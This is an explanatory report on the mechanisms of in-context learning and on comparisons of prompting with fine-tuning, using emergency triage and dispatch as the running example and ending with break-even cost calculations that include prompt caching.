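Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a model condenses its examples into one vector. They gave models examples such as "apple → red, lime → green", followed by a dummy query, "plum →". They copied a middle layer's activation vector at the last arrow, then inserted it while the model processed only "corn →". Across 18 simple tasks, the models kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy they had with the examples. Without the examples or the vector, they kept 10 to 20 per cent.

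Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to a small set of attention heads (10 of the 448 in one model). They added up those heads' average outputs for a task and called the sum a function vector. When the prompt contained no examples, adding this vector raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy on six tasks from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent, counting only questions the model could answer when given ten examples.

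In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Disabling function-vector heads sharply lowered accuracy on tasks with ten examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads that were not also strong function-vector heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads. Induction heads mattered more on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads during training, so pattern continuation may be an early stage of the more general mechanism.

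Induction heads still matter for some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing them left models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters no better than chance at predicting artificial token sequences.

The idea that one vector holds the whole task has fared less well in tests. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that such a vector acts like a single example made by blending the original examples, so they predicted it would fail on tasks that run in both directions, such as changing "a" to "A" but "B" to "b". Llama-7B switched the case of letters correctly every time when given ten examples, but only 55 per cent of the time with the vector, which is close to guessing.

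Xiong and colleagues recorded more of the examples' effect by storing average values of w and b for heads throughout the model, then applied these values to new queries without any examples. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Task | No examples | One task vector | Stored w and b | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating words | 0.0 | 49.2 | 67.2 | 68.8 |
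| Removing duplicates from a list | 0.0 | 9.4 | 65.6 | 76.6 |
| School mathematics | 58.8 | 73.7 | 78.6 | 90.8 |

For removing duplicates, the vector recovers little of the examples' effect, while the stored values recover most of it. That effect seems to depend on the query and on activations in many places, including those computed as the model writes its answer. A role prompt for emergency calls involves much more than removing duplicates, so a single "call-taker" vector is unlikely to capture it.

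These representations also mix the task with its presentation. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors for the same task were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice ones. They added vectors for "give the opposite" to Llama 3.1 70B as it completed "salty". The vector from open-ended English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 points. The one from multiple-choice examples raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the answer options in those prompts began with brackets. This may partly explain why changing a prompt's layout can alter a model's answers.

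### Inferring which task is meant

Another account concerns what a model computes more than which parts compute it. Most documents keep to one subject and purpose, so a model that predicts them well has to infer early on what kind of document it is processing. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a model treats a prompt the same way, using the examples as evidence about a hidden concept they share and answering according to the concepts that fit.

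Suppose the opening of a prompt leaves two possibilities: "follow the dispatch protocol", with a probability of 20 per cent, and "reassure the caller", with 80 per cent. Each past case in the prompt is three times likelier under the protocol. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then multiplies the odds by 3 for each case:

new odds = (20 / 80) × 3^k, where k is the number of cases

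| Past cases | Odds for the protocol | Probability of the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 43% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 3 | 6.75 | 87% |

A role statement would change the initial probability. If "You are an emergency operator" raised it to 50 per cent, three cases would then bring it to 96 per cent. The statement would therefore add 30 percentage points without any cases but only 9 with three. A past case that fits both possibilities equally well leaves the odds unchanged. Three nearly identical cases should count for less than three different ones, because the calculation assumes that each case is independent evidence.

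Xie and colleagues tested the idea by training small models on artificial text with known hidden concepts. The models learned from examples in the prompt and showed some of the same oddities as large models, such as sensitivity to the order of the examples. The simple calculation above can't produce this order sensitivity, because multiplication gives the same result in any order.

In a more recent test, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed language models sequences of flips from biased coins, a problem for which Bayes' rule gives an exact answer. The models updated their predictions broadly as Bayes' rule requires, and their errors came mainly from poor starting probabilities. The flips in the prompt outweighed explicit statements about the coin's bias. If this carries over to role prompts, a call-taker model may follow the past cases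 in its prompt where they conflict with its written rules, so a centre that changes its protocol should also replace the old transcripts.

Starting probabilities are a weak point of the account, however, because someone who can choose them freely can make almost any behaviour look Bayesian. Coin flips limit that freedom, but nobody can list all the tasks a model might infer from a real prompt.

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) divides a model's error into its distance from an ideal Bayesian predictor and the uncertainty about the task that even this predictor would have. Better training can reduce only the distance. More context reduces the uncertainty, but even an ideal predictor would make mistakes if the past cases in its prompt left the centre's policy unclear.

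### Gradient descent without changing the weights

Fine-tuning uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) showed that attention can do something equivalent while a model processes a prompt. *When Context Sticks* (2026) summarises their result as showing that one can construct a single attention layer that carries out a step of gradient descent.

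For example, the task might be to multiply by an unknown number m, with two examples in the prompt: 1 gives 2, and 2 gives 4. Gradient descent starts with m = 0. With a suitable measure of error, the first step sets m to the step size times the average of input × output. Here the average is (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) / 2 = 5, so a step size of 0.4 gives m = 2. For a new input of 3, the prediction is 6.

A simplified attention head can reach the same answer without storing m. It scores each example by multiplying its input by the new input, which gives 3 and 6. It multiplies each score by that example's output, 2 and 4 respectively, and adds the results to get 30. Dividing by the number of examples and multiplying by the step size gives 30 / 2 × 0.4 = 6. The head has used the examples as training data, but only its activations have changed.

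Most of the evidence comes from similarly simple settings. Transformers trained from scratch on such problems learned procedures close to gradient descent, but these models often used attention without softmax, the step that turns scores into shares. Dong, Jiang and colleagues found that information flowed between tokens in a Llama model much as it did in their simplified transformers. This is suggestive, but it does not show that Llama performs gradient descent. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) describes both the Bayesian and the gradient-descent accounts as models of stylised cases.

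The two accounts are also compatible. In simple linear problems, a procedure such as gradient descent can come close to the ideal Bayesian answer, so the Bayesian account may describe the result and the gradient descent account a way of computing it.

### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Brown and colleagues had left open whether a model learns a task from its prompt or only recognises it. Min and colleagues (2022) tested this by giving the examples random labels, so that an enthusiastic film review might be labelled "negative". Accuracy barely fell, although it should have fallen sharply if the models were learning the link between reviews and labels from the examples. The result suggested that the examples mainly helped the models recognise a familiar task.

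Chlon and Huang explain that examples can help even when their labels carry no information, because they still show the format, the subject and the set of possible answers. Suppose a triage model without examples assigns only 10 per cent of its probability to the digits 1 to 5, or 2 per cent each, and the rest to ordinary words. Adding past cases with random urgency levels to the prompt could raise each digit's probability to about 20 per cent. The correct level would then be ten times as likely, although the model has learned nothing about urgency.

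Later work limits the finding. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) measured the probability that models assigned to the correct label, which is a finer measure than accuracy. Where correct examples had helped, random labels almost always made predictions significantly worse. Models also did better than chance at identifying the author of a text, a new task that they could not simply have recognised.

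*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) separated recognition from learning by comparing random labels with abstract ones. Abstract labels are arbitrary symbols that consistently replace the real labels, so a model has to learn from the examples what each one means. Larger models and more examples improved performance with abstract labels but not with random ones. With the largest model and more than 16 examples, abstract labels gave better results than random ones.

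The models in these studies are now old, but more recent results support the same conclusion. In the fruit-map puzzle described earlier, GPT-6.1-Terra used 32 examples to answer questions about a map that could not have been in its training data. An emergency centre should therefore be careful with its past cases despite the random-label result, because a strong model may well learn from a wrong urgency level.

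### How a model represents a role

The best-known work on roles inside a model concerns character traits. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators compared a model's activations under system prompts that called for a trait, such as flattery, and under prompts that called for its opposite. The average difference is the trait's persona vector. Adding the flattery vector to the activations made the model flatter users more. How strongly a trait's vector was present in the activations just before the model began an answer also helped predict how strongly the answer would show that trait.

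A system prompt can measurably change the activations before the model writes anything. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses a single Bayesian model to describe both prompting and adding vectors to activations. But flattery is a general manner, whereas an emergency operator needs to know what to ask and when to send an ambulance. The existence of a vector for flattery does not show that there is one for "emergency operator", or that strengthening it would make the decisions more accurate.

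Evidence about instructions applies more closely to full role prompts. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from short written instructions, such as one to match countries with their capitals, and from examples of the same tasks. Of the 20 most important attention heads for each method, only 4 were the same in the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and 7 in the 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2.

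Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone. Some of this gain came from the intervention being stronger, since adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well. Still, the small overlap suggests that rules and past cases affect a model through partly different mechanisms, which is a reason to include both in a role prompt.

### Existing skills and missing ones

On these accounts, a prompt should bring out a skill the model already has more readily than it creates a new one. Todd and colleagues describe a function vector as a trigger for a procedure that the rest of the network carries out, so the network must already contain the procedure. In the Bayesian account, a task that starts at a probability of one in a million reaches only about 27 in a million after three cases of the kind in the table. It would take 13 such cases to make the task more likely than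 not, and a task that starts at zero would never become likely. The gradient-descent account leaves more room for new learning, but researchers have demonstrated it mainly for simple relationships.

A prompt can fail to make a model use knowledge stored in its weights. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model on artificial facts, comparable to the country and building date of famous landmarks. The model could recall a fact when the surrounding words indicated which kind to give, but it almost always failed when it had to infer the kind from pairs like "Niagara Falls, Canada" and "Colosseum, Italy". After fine-tuning on such pairs for half of the subjects, it also succeeded on the other half, because it had learned a way to use facts it already had. Commercial models have had much more varied training, including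 instruction tuning, so this result may not apply to them.

For the emergency centre, a prompt should work well for drawing on the model's general knowledge of CPR and for supplying a short local rule, such as which priority code to use. It is less likely to give the model an experienced dispatcher's judgement about vague calls if that judgement is neither in the weights nor simple enough to infer from a few transcripts. Fine-tuning on thousands of past decisions would help most with these calls, if those decisions were good.

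## Does a prompted model perform as well as a fine-tuned one?

On emergency tasks, small fine-tuned models have often matched human decisions as closely as far larger prompted models, and sometimes more closely. But most of these comparisons gave the fine-tuned model hundreds or thousands of past cases and the prompted model none. They show that past cases are useful, but not whether a developer should fine-tune on them or put them in the prompt. Controlled studies that used the same material for fine-tuning and for prompting have had mixed results.

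### The early dispute

Liu and colleagues (2022) concluded that fine-tuning a model on a few examples works better than putting the examples in its prompt. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, list this among several studies that compared the two methods under unequal conditions, such as different model sizes or numbers of examples. They also criticise studies whose results favoured prompting, some of which fine-tuned for only one pass through the data.

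Mosbach and colleagues (2023) tried to make the comparison fair by using the same models and the same number of examples for both methods. The fine-tuned models handled unfamiliar kinds of test question about as well as the prompted ones, although earlier work had suggested they would do badly. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) used longer context windows to test prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples, and found that results on difficult tasks could keep improving as examples were added. Which method performs better therefore depends on how many examples each receives and how much the test questions differ from those examples.

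### The same facts in the prompt or in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same new facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. One set had 3,600 sentences about invented celebrities. For some of these people, the name always came before the description. For example, a sentence might say that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. The test reversed this order, giving the description first and then four names to choose from.

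The model was almost always right when the sentences were in its prompt, but after fine-tuning on them it was almost always wrong and did worse than guessing. It gave the highest probability to other names, which had followed descriptions in the training text. An emergency centre could have the same problem if it fine-tuned a model on the sentence "Reports of a gas smell go to the utility line." The model might complete that sentence correctly but fail when a dispatcher asks which calls go to the utility line.

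The gap was smaller when the facts supported one another. In a second test, 2,200 short articles described 110 categories of animals and objects under made-up names. Fine-tuning now produced some correct reversals, probably because the model could also infer the answer from related facts. Prompting still did moderately better, even though the prompt held only a random eighth of the articles. Neither method did well on categories for which the articles gave only one fact.

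The prompt's advantage also depended on the model and the wording. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning did better on some tests, including one that required drawing a conclusion from two statements. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words made the larger model much worse at using its prompt.

Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning by putting the material in a model's prompt, having the model write out rephrasings, reversals and conclusions, and adding these to the training text. Fine-tuning on the expanded text did about as well as putting the material in the prompt on the celebrity test, and better on several other tests. So the original failure came largely from training text that stated each fact in only one way. A centre that fine-tunes on its protocols should probably state each rule in several ways.

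Rules that a model has to carry out are even harder to train in. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, fine-tuned models on the text of short invented computer programs, then asked for the programs' results without showing the text again. The models learned little or nothing from the text alone. The method worked only when the training data also included other programs, with both their text and examples of their results. With this added training, Qwen3-14B got 37 per cent of the results right for programs it had seen only as text.

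One program text then taught the model about as much as 100 worked examples. But the models still followed a program more reliably when its text was in the prompt. They also learned less from programs written in ordinary English, as emergency protocols are, than from the same programs in code.

The study also shows a risk of training only on past cases. Cook and colleagues taught GPT-4o ciphers that move each letter a number of places along the alphabet, using examples in which some shifts were much more common than others. The model did worse on the rare shifts. Adding the cipher's rule to the training data gave the best results. Emergency records are also uneven, with many minor complaints and few cardiac arrests, so a centre that fine-tunes a model on them may need to include the written protocol too.

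### Learning a pattern from examples

Call-takers also need to learn patterns that nobody has written down, such as which vague descriptions tend to be serious. Ghosh and colleagues tested a simple version of this with invented languages, whose strings follow a hidden grammar. In one language, a string joins several blocks, and a block can be 658731, made of 65, 87 and 31. They gave 18 models (0.5 to 13 billion parameters) sample strings without instructions, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They measured whether each model gave new correct strings a higher probability than strings with a single error, such as 658732 in place of 658731.

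The score is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen correct string a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the most that fit in every model's prompt, the averages for different model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. Fine-tuning also did better when both methods used the same number of strings, except in a few models, including Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, where prompting came close.

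Fine-tuning lost this advantage when the grammar changed. The researchers altered between one and five rules and tested the models on the new languages without further training. The two methods performed about equally, and both did well only on the language closest to the original. By analogy, a model fine-tuned on a centre's past calls might do best on similar calls but have no advantage in an unfamiliar kind of disaster.

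These models had no instruction tuning, and the strings had no meaning, so the results may not carry over to a full role prompt. They are still consistent with those of Lampinen and colleagues. A prompt seems better for using a stated fact in a new way, and fine-tuning for learning a pattern from many similar examples. A centre's transfer rules are stated facts, while its nurses' past urgency ratings are closer to a set of similar examples.

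### When fine-tuning overtakes the prompt

Chlon and Huang give a condition for when fine-tuning is the better choice. Let L_A(N) be the expected loss of a model with N examples in its prompt, and L_B(n) the expected loss of a model trained on n examples, both on new queries of the same kind. Training wins when

L_B(n) < L_A(N)

The loss on one query is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. The loss is 1 bit at a probability of 50 per cent and 2 bits at 25 per cent. The condition nearly defines "better", but it shows that n and N can differ. A prompt can hold only a limited number of cases, and a training set can be far larger.

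Suppose a triage model with 12 past cases in its prompt always gives the nurse's level a probability of 50 per cent, for a loss of 1 bit. If the model were instead fine-tuned on 100 cases, it might give the nurse's level 40 per cent, for a loss of 1.32 bits. Fine-tuned on 5,000, it might give 60 per cent, for a loss of 0.74 bits. The prompted model's loss is lower than the first fine-tuned model's and higher than the second's, so the two learning curves, which show loss against the number of examples, cross somewhere between 100 and 5,000 examples.

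Curves like these can cross because the first few examples in a prompt help most, by showing the model which task is meant. Later examples add less, until the context window is full. Fine-tuning on a handful of examples may barely change the model, or may fit quirks of those examples, but performance can keep improving over thousands of them.

Chlon and Huang compared two ways to predict the air pressure on a new wing section, and which did better depended on how many earlier designs were available. Neither used a language model, but one predicted the pressure from the most similar earlier designs, much as a prompt with retrieval would. The other trained a small neural network. The first method's loss fell from 4.96 bits with 4 designs to 3.65 with 128 and 3.30 with 512. The network did worse with few designs, but its loss was only 2.34 bits with 128.

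In a second experiment, a small transformer could use only the last 8 or 16 examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning overtook the 8-example prompt when the training set reached 128 examples, and the 16-example prompt when it reached 256. Prompting performed better than fine-tuning when all the examples fitted in the prompt.

A prompted model can do worse than a fine-tuned one even when all the training material fits in the prompt. GPT-2 did better after fine-tuning on passages of Shakespeare than with the same passages in its prompt, by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token. Current models are much better at using a prompt than GPT-2, so the gap would probably be smaller with them.

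A centre could find out whether the prompted or fine-tuned version of a model works better for it by scoring both on new cases. Chlon and Huang provide a statistical test that compares the two one case at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough. In 64,000 trials with GPT-2, it picked the better option 61,948 times and the worse one 4 times. However, the test compares average losses, and a model with a good average can still miss rare emergencies.

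### A benchmark on emergency-department cases

The most detailed comparison on emergency cases is *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (Zhang, Guo and Gong, August 2026). It used 2,083 American cases and the same three tasks as Gaber and colleagues: urgency level, specialists and diagnoses.

The researchers trained eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 60 per cent of the cases, used 20 per cent to check the training, and tested on the other 20 per cent. They tried full fine-tuning, LoRA and prefix tuning, which leaves the weights fixed and trains extra vectors that act like artificial tokens at every layer. For comparison, they tested the small models without this training and two commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using only a prompt.

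The triage prompt included a role statement describing a nurse with emergency and triage experience, a short definition of each urgency level, the patient's history and vital signs, and an output format. It contained no past cases or retrieved documents. The table shows the percentages for the two commercial models and two of the small ones.

| Model | Exact urgency level | Exact, or one level too urgent | Specialists matched | Diagnoses matched |
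|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 62.7 | 82.5 | 71.0 | 74.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 57.9 | 76.8 | 70.7 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 48.1 | 50.3 | 60.6 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, LoRA | 66.0 | 80.6 | 73.9 | 60.3 |
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 53.6 | 57.9 | 63.9 | 61.2 |
| Mistral-7B, LoRA | 65.7 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 67.1 |

Training helped the small models. LoRA raised Qwen3-4B's exact accuracy by 18 points, and full fine-tuning took the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, from 29.4 to 65.3 per cent. Prefix tuning was less consistent, and two of the larger models did worse at exact triage with it than with the prompt alone.

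The evidence that a small trained model beats prompted Sonnet at triage is much weaker. The best LoRA model led by 3.3 points on exact accuracy. The percentages fit a test set of 418 patients, so the lead is about 14 patients. Sonnet's accuracy of 62.7 per cent has a standard error of √(0.627 × 0.373/418), or 2.4 points, which gives a 95 per cent margin of error of about 4.6 points either way. If the two scores came from separate groups of patients, the margin on the difference would be about 6.5 points, about twice the lead.

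Both models rated the same patients, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Even so, a lead of 14 patients would be statistically significant only if there were at most about 50 patients on whom one model was right and the other wrong. Since each model was wrong about a third of the time, they would have to make mostly the same mistakes. Qwen3-4B with LoRA was also the best of 24 combinations of model and training method, and the best of many scores tends to be partly due to luck.

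Sonnet led on the more lenient score, called range accuracy, but this score is not very informative here. Almost all the patients were at level 2 (46.2 per cent) or level 3 (45.0 per cent), so a program that always answered "level 2" would score about 91 per cent, higher than any of the models, without ever identifying a level 1 patient. The published figures also contain an error, since the untrained Qwen2.5-3B has a lower range accuracy than exact accuracy, which is impossible by definition.

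The distribution of patients also helps explain how a model with 1 billion parameters could reach 65 per cent. This hospital's nurses used levels 2 and 3 for nearly everyone in the data, so in training the model mainly had to learn to tell those two levels apart. The prompt described five levels but not how common each was. Adding that information would be easy and might narrow the gap.

Level 1 patients need immediate treatment, so they are the most dangerous for a triage system to miss. Mistral-7B with LoRA identified 8 of the 33 in the test set. Sonnet identified none, placing 30 at level 2 and 3 at level 3. If the two models were equally good at recognising these patients, the chance that all eight differences would favour the same model would be one in 128, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But Mistral's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 41 per cent, and even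 41 per cent is too low to rely on.

The prompted models outperformed the fine-tuned ones most clearly on diagnosis. Sonnet matched 74.4 per cent of diagnoses, while the best fine-tuned model, Mistral-7B with prefix tuning, matched 68.8 per cent. This fits the idea that fine-tuning teaches a hospital's habits more easily than it adds medical knowledge. About 1,250 training cases can show a small model how nurses assign levels, but they cover only a fraction of possible diagnoses.

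The specialist scores are harder to interpret. The hospital's records contained no referrals, so Sonnet 4.5 generated the referrals used as the correct answers from the final diagnoses. The small models then trained on Sonnet's answers, while the prompted models were given no examples of them.

The cases also differed from those in real triage. The patient histories came from discharge notes, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay, so they may contain details that a nurse would not have had when the patient arrived. The researchers also excluded patients recorded as deceased, which may have removed some of the most urgent cases.

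The benchmark's main limit as a comparison with prompting is that it did not test in-context learning at its best. In Zhou and Li's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained more than any other model from having past cases in the prompt. A prompt with several level 1 cases, retrieved from the same 1,250 training cases, might have helped Sonnet recognise more level 1 patients. Sonnet 4.5 is also no longer among the strongest models.

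### Fine-tuning on more than 100,000 children's cases

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) used much more training data in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with a memory-saving form of LoRA on 117,247 records from a children's hospital and 245 practice cases from the Emergency Severity Index handbook. The test set had 353 patients. The table shows how often each model's level differed from the nurse's, and how often it was less or more urgent.

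| Model | Different from nurse (%) | Less urgent (%) | More urgent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 57.0 | 7.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with retrieved handbook text | 48.2 | 10.3 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 51.7 | 20.7 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 25.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |

Fine-tuning halved the small model's disagreement with the nurses and made it much better than prompted GPT-4o, by far more than sampling error could explain. The model disagreed with the nurses on 42.3 per cent of patients after training on 2,000 records and on 35.5 per cent after 10,000, and it reached its best result only after roughly 70,000 to 80,000.

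The fine-tuned model agreed with the nurses most often, but GPT-4o made fewer of the dangerous errors. GPT-4o rated 8 level 2 patients as less urgent than they were, compared with 22 for the fine-tuned model. It did so by rating half of all patients as more urgent than they were, which would overwhelm a busy department. A developer could also try to make the fine-tuned model more cautious.

The nurses' levels are an uncertain standard. Physicians who reviewed the first 100 test cases agreed with the nurse on 74. The fine-tuned model agreed with the nurses about as often, so much of its remaining disagreement could reflect variation among the nurses. Fine-tuning also teaches a model to reproduce the hospital's habits, good or bad. A prompted model that followed the handbook more strictly than the nurses did would be marked wrong where its answers differed from theirs.

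Most of the improvement seems to come from the records, and little from using a generative model. Aljohani and colleagues also trained BERT, a much older and smaller model that can sort text into categories but not hold a conversation. It disagreed with the nurses on 29.3 per cent of patients, only about 12 more patients than the fine-tuned Qwen model. A centre with many labelled records may not need a large language model for a task whose output is a single number.

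Changing the prompt of the fine-tuned model made it worse. When the researchers added retrieved handbook text, disagreement rose from 25.9 to 66.2 per cent. They also ran the model as three agents with different triage roles, such as one that put safety first and one that followed the guidelines strictly, and took a majority vote. This raised disagreement from 25.9 to 33.2 per cent and nearly doubled under-triage, to 25.0 per cent. The model had been trained on short patient summaries, which may have made it less able to use other kinds of prompt. A centre that fine-tunes a model should therefore test it with the exact prompt it plans to use, and include retrieved documents in the training data if the prompt will contain them.

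### Security incidents, power grids and campus dispatch

Researchers have also fine-tuned models for other operator jobs, with similar gaps in the comparisons.

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) built a system that reads the logs of a cyberattack and recommends how to contain it and restore the network (*Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*). They fine-tuned a model with 14 billion parameters on 68,000 incidents. The system retrieves current information on threats, generates three possible actions at each step, simulates the consequences of each, and picks the one that should lead to the fastest recovery. They measured recovery time as the number of actions needed, counting actions with unnecessary steps twice.

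The system needed an average of 13.5 steps, and prompted Gemini 2.5, the best of three much larger models, needed 16.2. The system's average rose to 25 without fine-tuning and to 21 without the simulation step, so the fine-tuned model with retrieval alone did worse than prompted Gemini. Since the large models seem to have worked without the simulation step, the result does not show that fine-tuning by itself beats a good prompt. Recovery also failed in nearly the same share of incidents, at 3.0 and 3.3 per cent.

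Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, studied how grid operators should respond when a utility cuts power to some lines to prevent wildfires. A language model can open up to three more lines to relieve the rest of the network. They used an optimisation program to find good answers for 200 simulated emergencies and fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on part of this set. They then trained it further on pairs of answers, so that it would favour the one that kept voltages closer to normal.

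With a prompt alone, half of the model's plans failed in a detailed simulation of the grid. Fine-tuning reduced this to less than 10 per cent. But the prompted model had little basis for choosing a good plan. Its prompt described which lines belonged together without giving the electrical values needed to calculate power flows, and it included none of the solved emergencies used for fine-tuning. A small conventional neural network trained on the same solutions had the lowest failure rate, although its plans were occasionally very expensive.

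Campus dispatch is the job closest to the emergency operator in the running example. *Improving Emotional Support Delivery in Text-Based Community Safety Reporting* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on 31,359 messages that dispatchers had sent through a safety app. The model writes the dispatcher's next message from a summary of the incident and the conversation so far. The human evaluation surveyed 17 undergraduates, too few to detect anything but large differences. Students are also better able to judge whether a reply is reassuring than whether a dispatcher should have sent help sooner.

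### Prompt optimisers as an alternative

Besides fine-tuning a model or writing a prompt by hand, developers with hundreds of past cases can use a prompt optimiser, such as the program by Kulin and colleagues, which uses those cases to improve the prompt automatically. Like fine-tuning, it learns from training data, but the result is text that people can read and edit.

*GEPA* (2025) describes one of the best-known prompt optimisers. It runs a prompt on some examples, has a language model read the attempts and explain what went wrong, and uses the explanation to write a new version. It keeps several versions that each do best on different examples, so a prompt that handles a rare kind of case well can be kept even if its average score is lower. In the paper's tests, the optimiser scored higher on average and needed far fewer trial runs than GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes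 a model's weights to make better-scoring answers more likely.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), or ACE, describes a method that builds a list of lessons from a model's successes and failures. One part attempts the task, another draws lessons from the result, and a third adds them to the list or edits existing entries. ACE changes entries individually because repeatedly rewriting a whole prompt tends to shorten it and lose useful details. The entries are pieces of advice rather than whole cases like those EvoTaskTree stores. In an emergency centre, an entry might resemble the sample prompt's rule about gasping and snoring.

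The tests in these two papers covered tasks such as answering questions, using software tools and analysing financial documents, and ACE was compared mainly with other ways of improving a prompt. Neither paper shows how an optimised prompt would compare with fine-tuning on emergency cases. Zhang and colleagues' data would allow a fair test. An optimiser could revise Sonnet's triage prompt using the same 1,250 training cases that the small models received, and retrieval could add the most similar of those cases to the prompt for each new patient.

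## What does each approach cost to run and to change?

A long role prompt adds to the cost of every request, because the software has to send it each time. Fine-tuning costs money up front, because the centre has to collect and check past cases, pay for the training and test the result. After that, each request can be much shorter. Whether fine-tuning saves money depends on how many requests the centre makes before it has to train again.

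### The break-even number

Let F be the one-off cost of fine-tuning, beyond what it costs to write and test a prompt. Let c_p be the cost of one request to the prompted model and c_t the cost of one request to the fine-tuned model. After N requests, the prompted model has cost N × c_p and the fine-tuned one F + N × c_t. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives the break-even number:

N* = F / (c_p − c_t)

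Fine-tuning is cheaper beyond N* requests if c_t is less than c_p. Otherwise, it never pays for itself. The formula compares only costs, so it assumes that both models do the job equally well.

Gemini 3.8 Flash is a convenient example because customers can fine-tune it. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists a standard price of $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, with a half-price offer until the end of 2026. A fine-tuned version costs the same per token as the original model on the global endpoint, which lets Google process the request in any region.

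If the role prompt has 20,000 tokens, the conversation so far has 500 and the reply has 100, the reply costs $0.0315 with the prompted model (c_p). The fine-tuned model needs only a 1,000-token prompt, so the same reply costs $0.0030 (c_t).

Most of F is staff time. If employees spend three minutes on each of 5,000 past calls and another 75 hours on testing, at $60 an hour, that comes to $19,500. The training fee is small by comparison. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1, so three passes over 5,000 cases of 1,000 tokens each would cost $375. F is therefore about $20,000, and

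N* = 20,000 / (0.0315 − 0.0030) ≈ 702,000 requests

If each phone call involves 20 requests, the break-even point is about 35,000 calls, roughly what Lake County's AI call-taker handled within months. This calculation leaves out caching, which changes the answer a great deal.

### Prompt caching

Every layer computes two vectors for each token, a key that attention heads use to score the token and a value that they take from it. Both depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two requests with the same opening therefore produce the same keys and values for that opening, and the provider can store and reuse them, which is called prompt caching.

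A provider can reuse its processing of an earlier prompt only up to the first token that differs. If a prompt begins with the time of the call, the provider can reuse almost nothing. A developer should therefore put the role statement, rules, output format and fixed past cases first, and the retrieved document and live conversation last.

Providers usually charge extra to store the text and much less to read it back. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists storage on most models at 1.25 times the normal input price for five minutes, or twice that price for an hour, and each later reading at a tenth of it. Sending the same prompt twice within five minutes therefore costs 1.35 times its normal price with caching, compared with 2 times without. With the one-hour option, caching starts to save money on the third request. Requests within one phone call come seconds apart, so even a quiet centre can use the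 cache for every request after the first.

Reading cached text with Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $0.15 per million tokens. The table shows how this price and two other differences between the models affect the break-even point. F is $20,000 throughout.

| Situation | Prompted, per request | Fine-tuned, per request | Break-even in phone calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | $0.0315 | $0.0030 | 35,000 |
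| Caching | $0.0045 | $0.0030 | 667,000 |
| Caching, and only the prompted model writes 500 tokens of reasoning | $0.0083 | $0.0030 | 190,000 |
| Caching, with both models on an American or European endpoint | $0.0050 | $0.0050 | Never |

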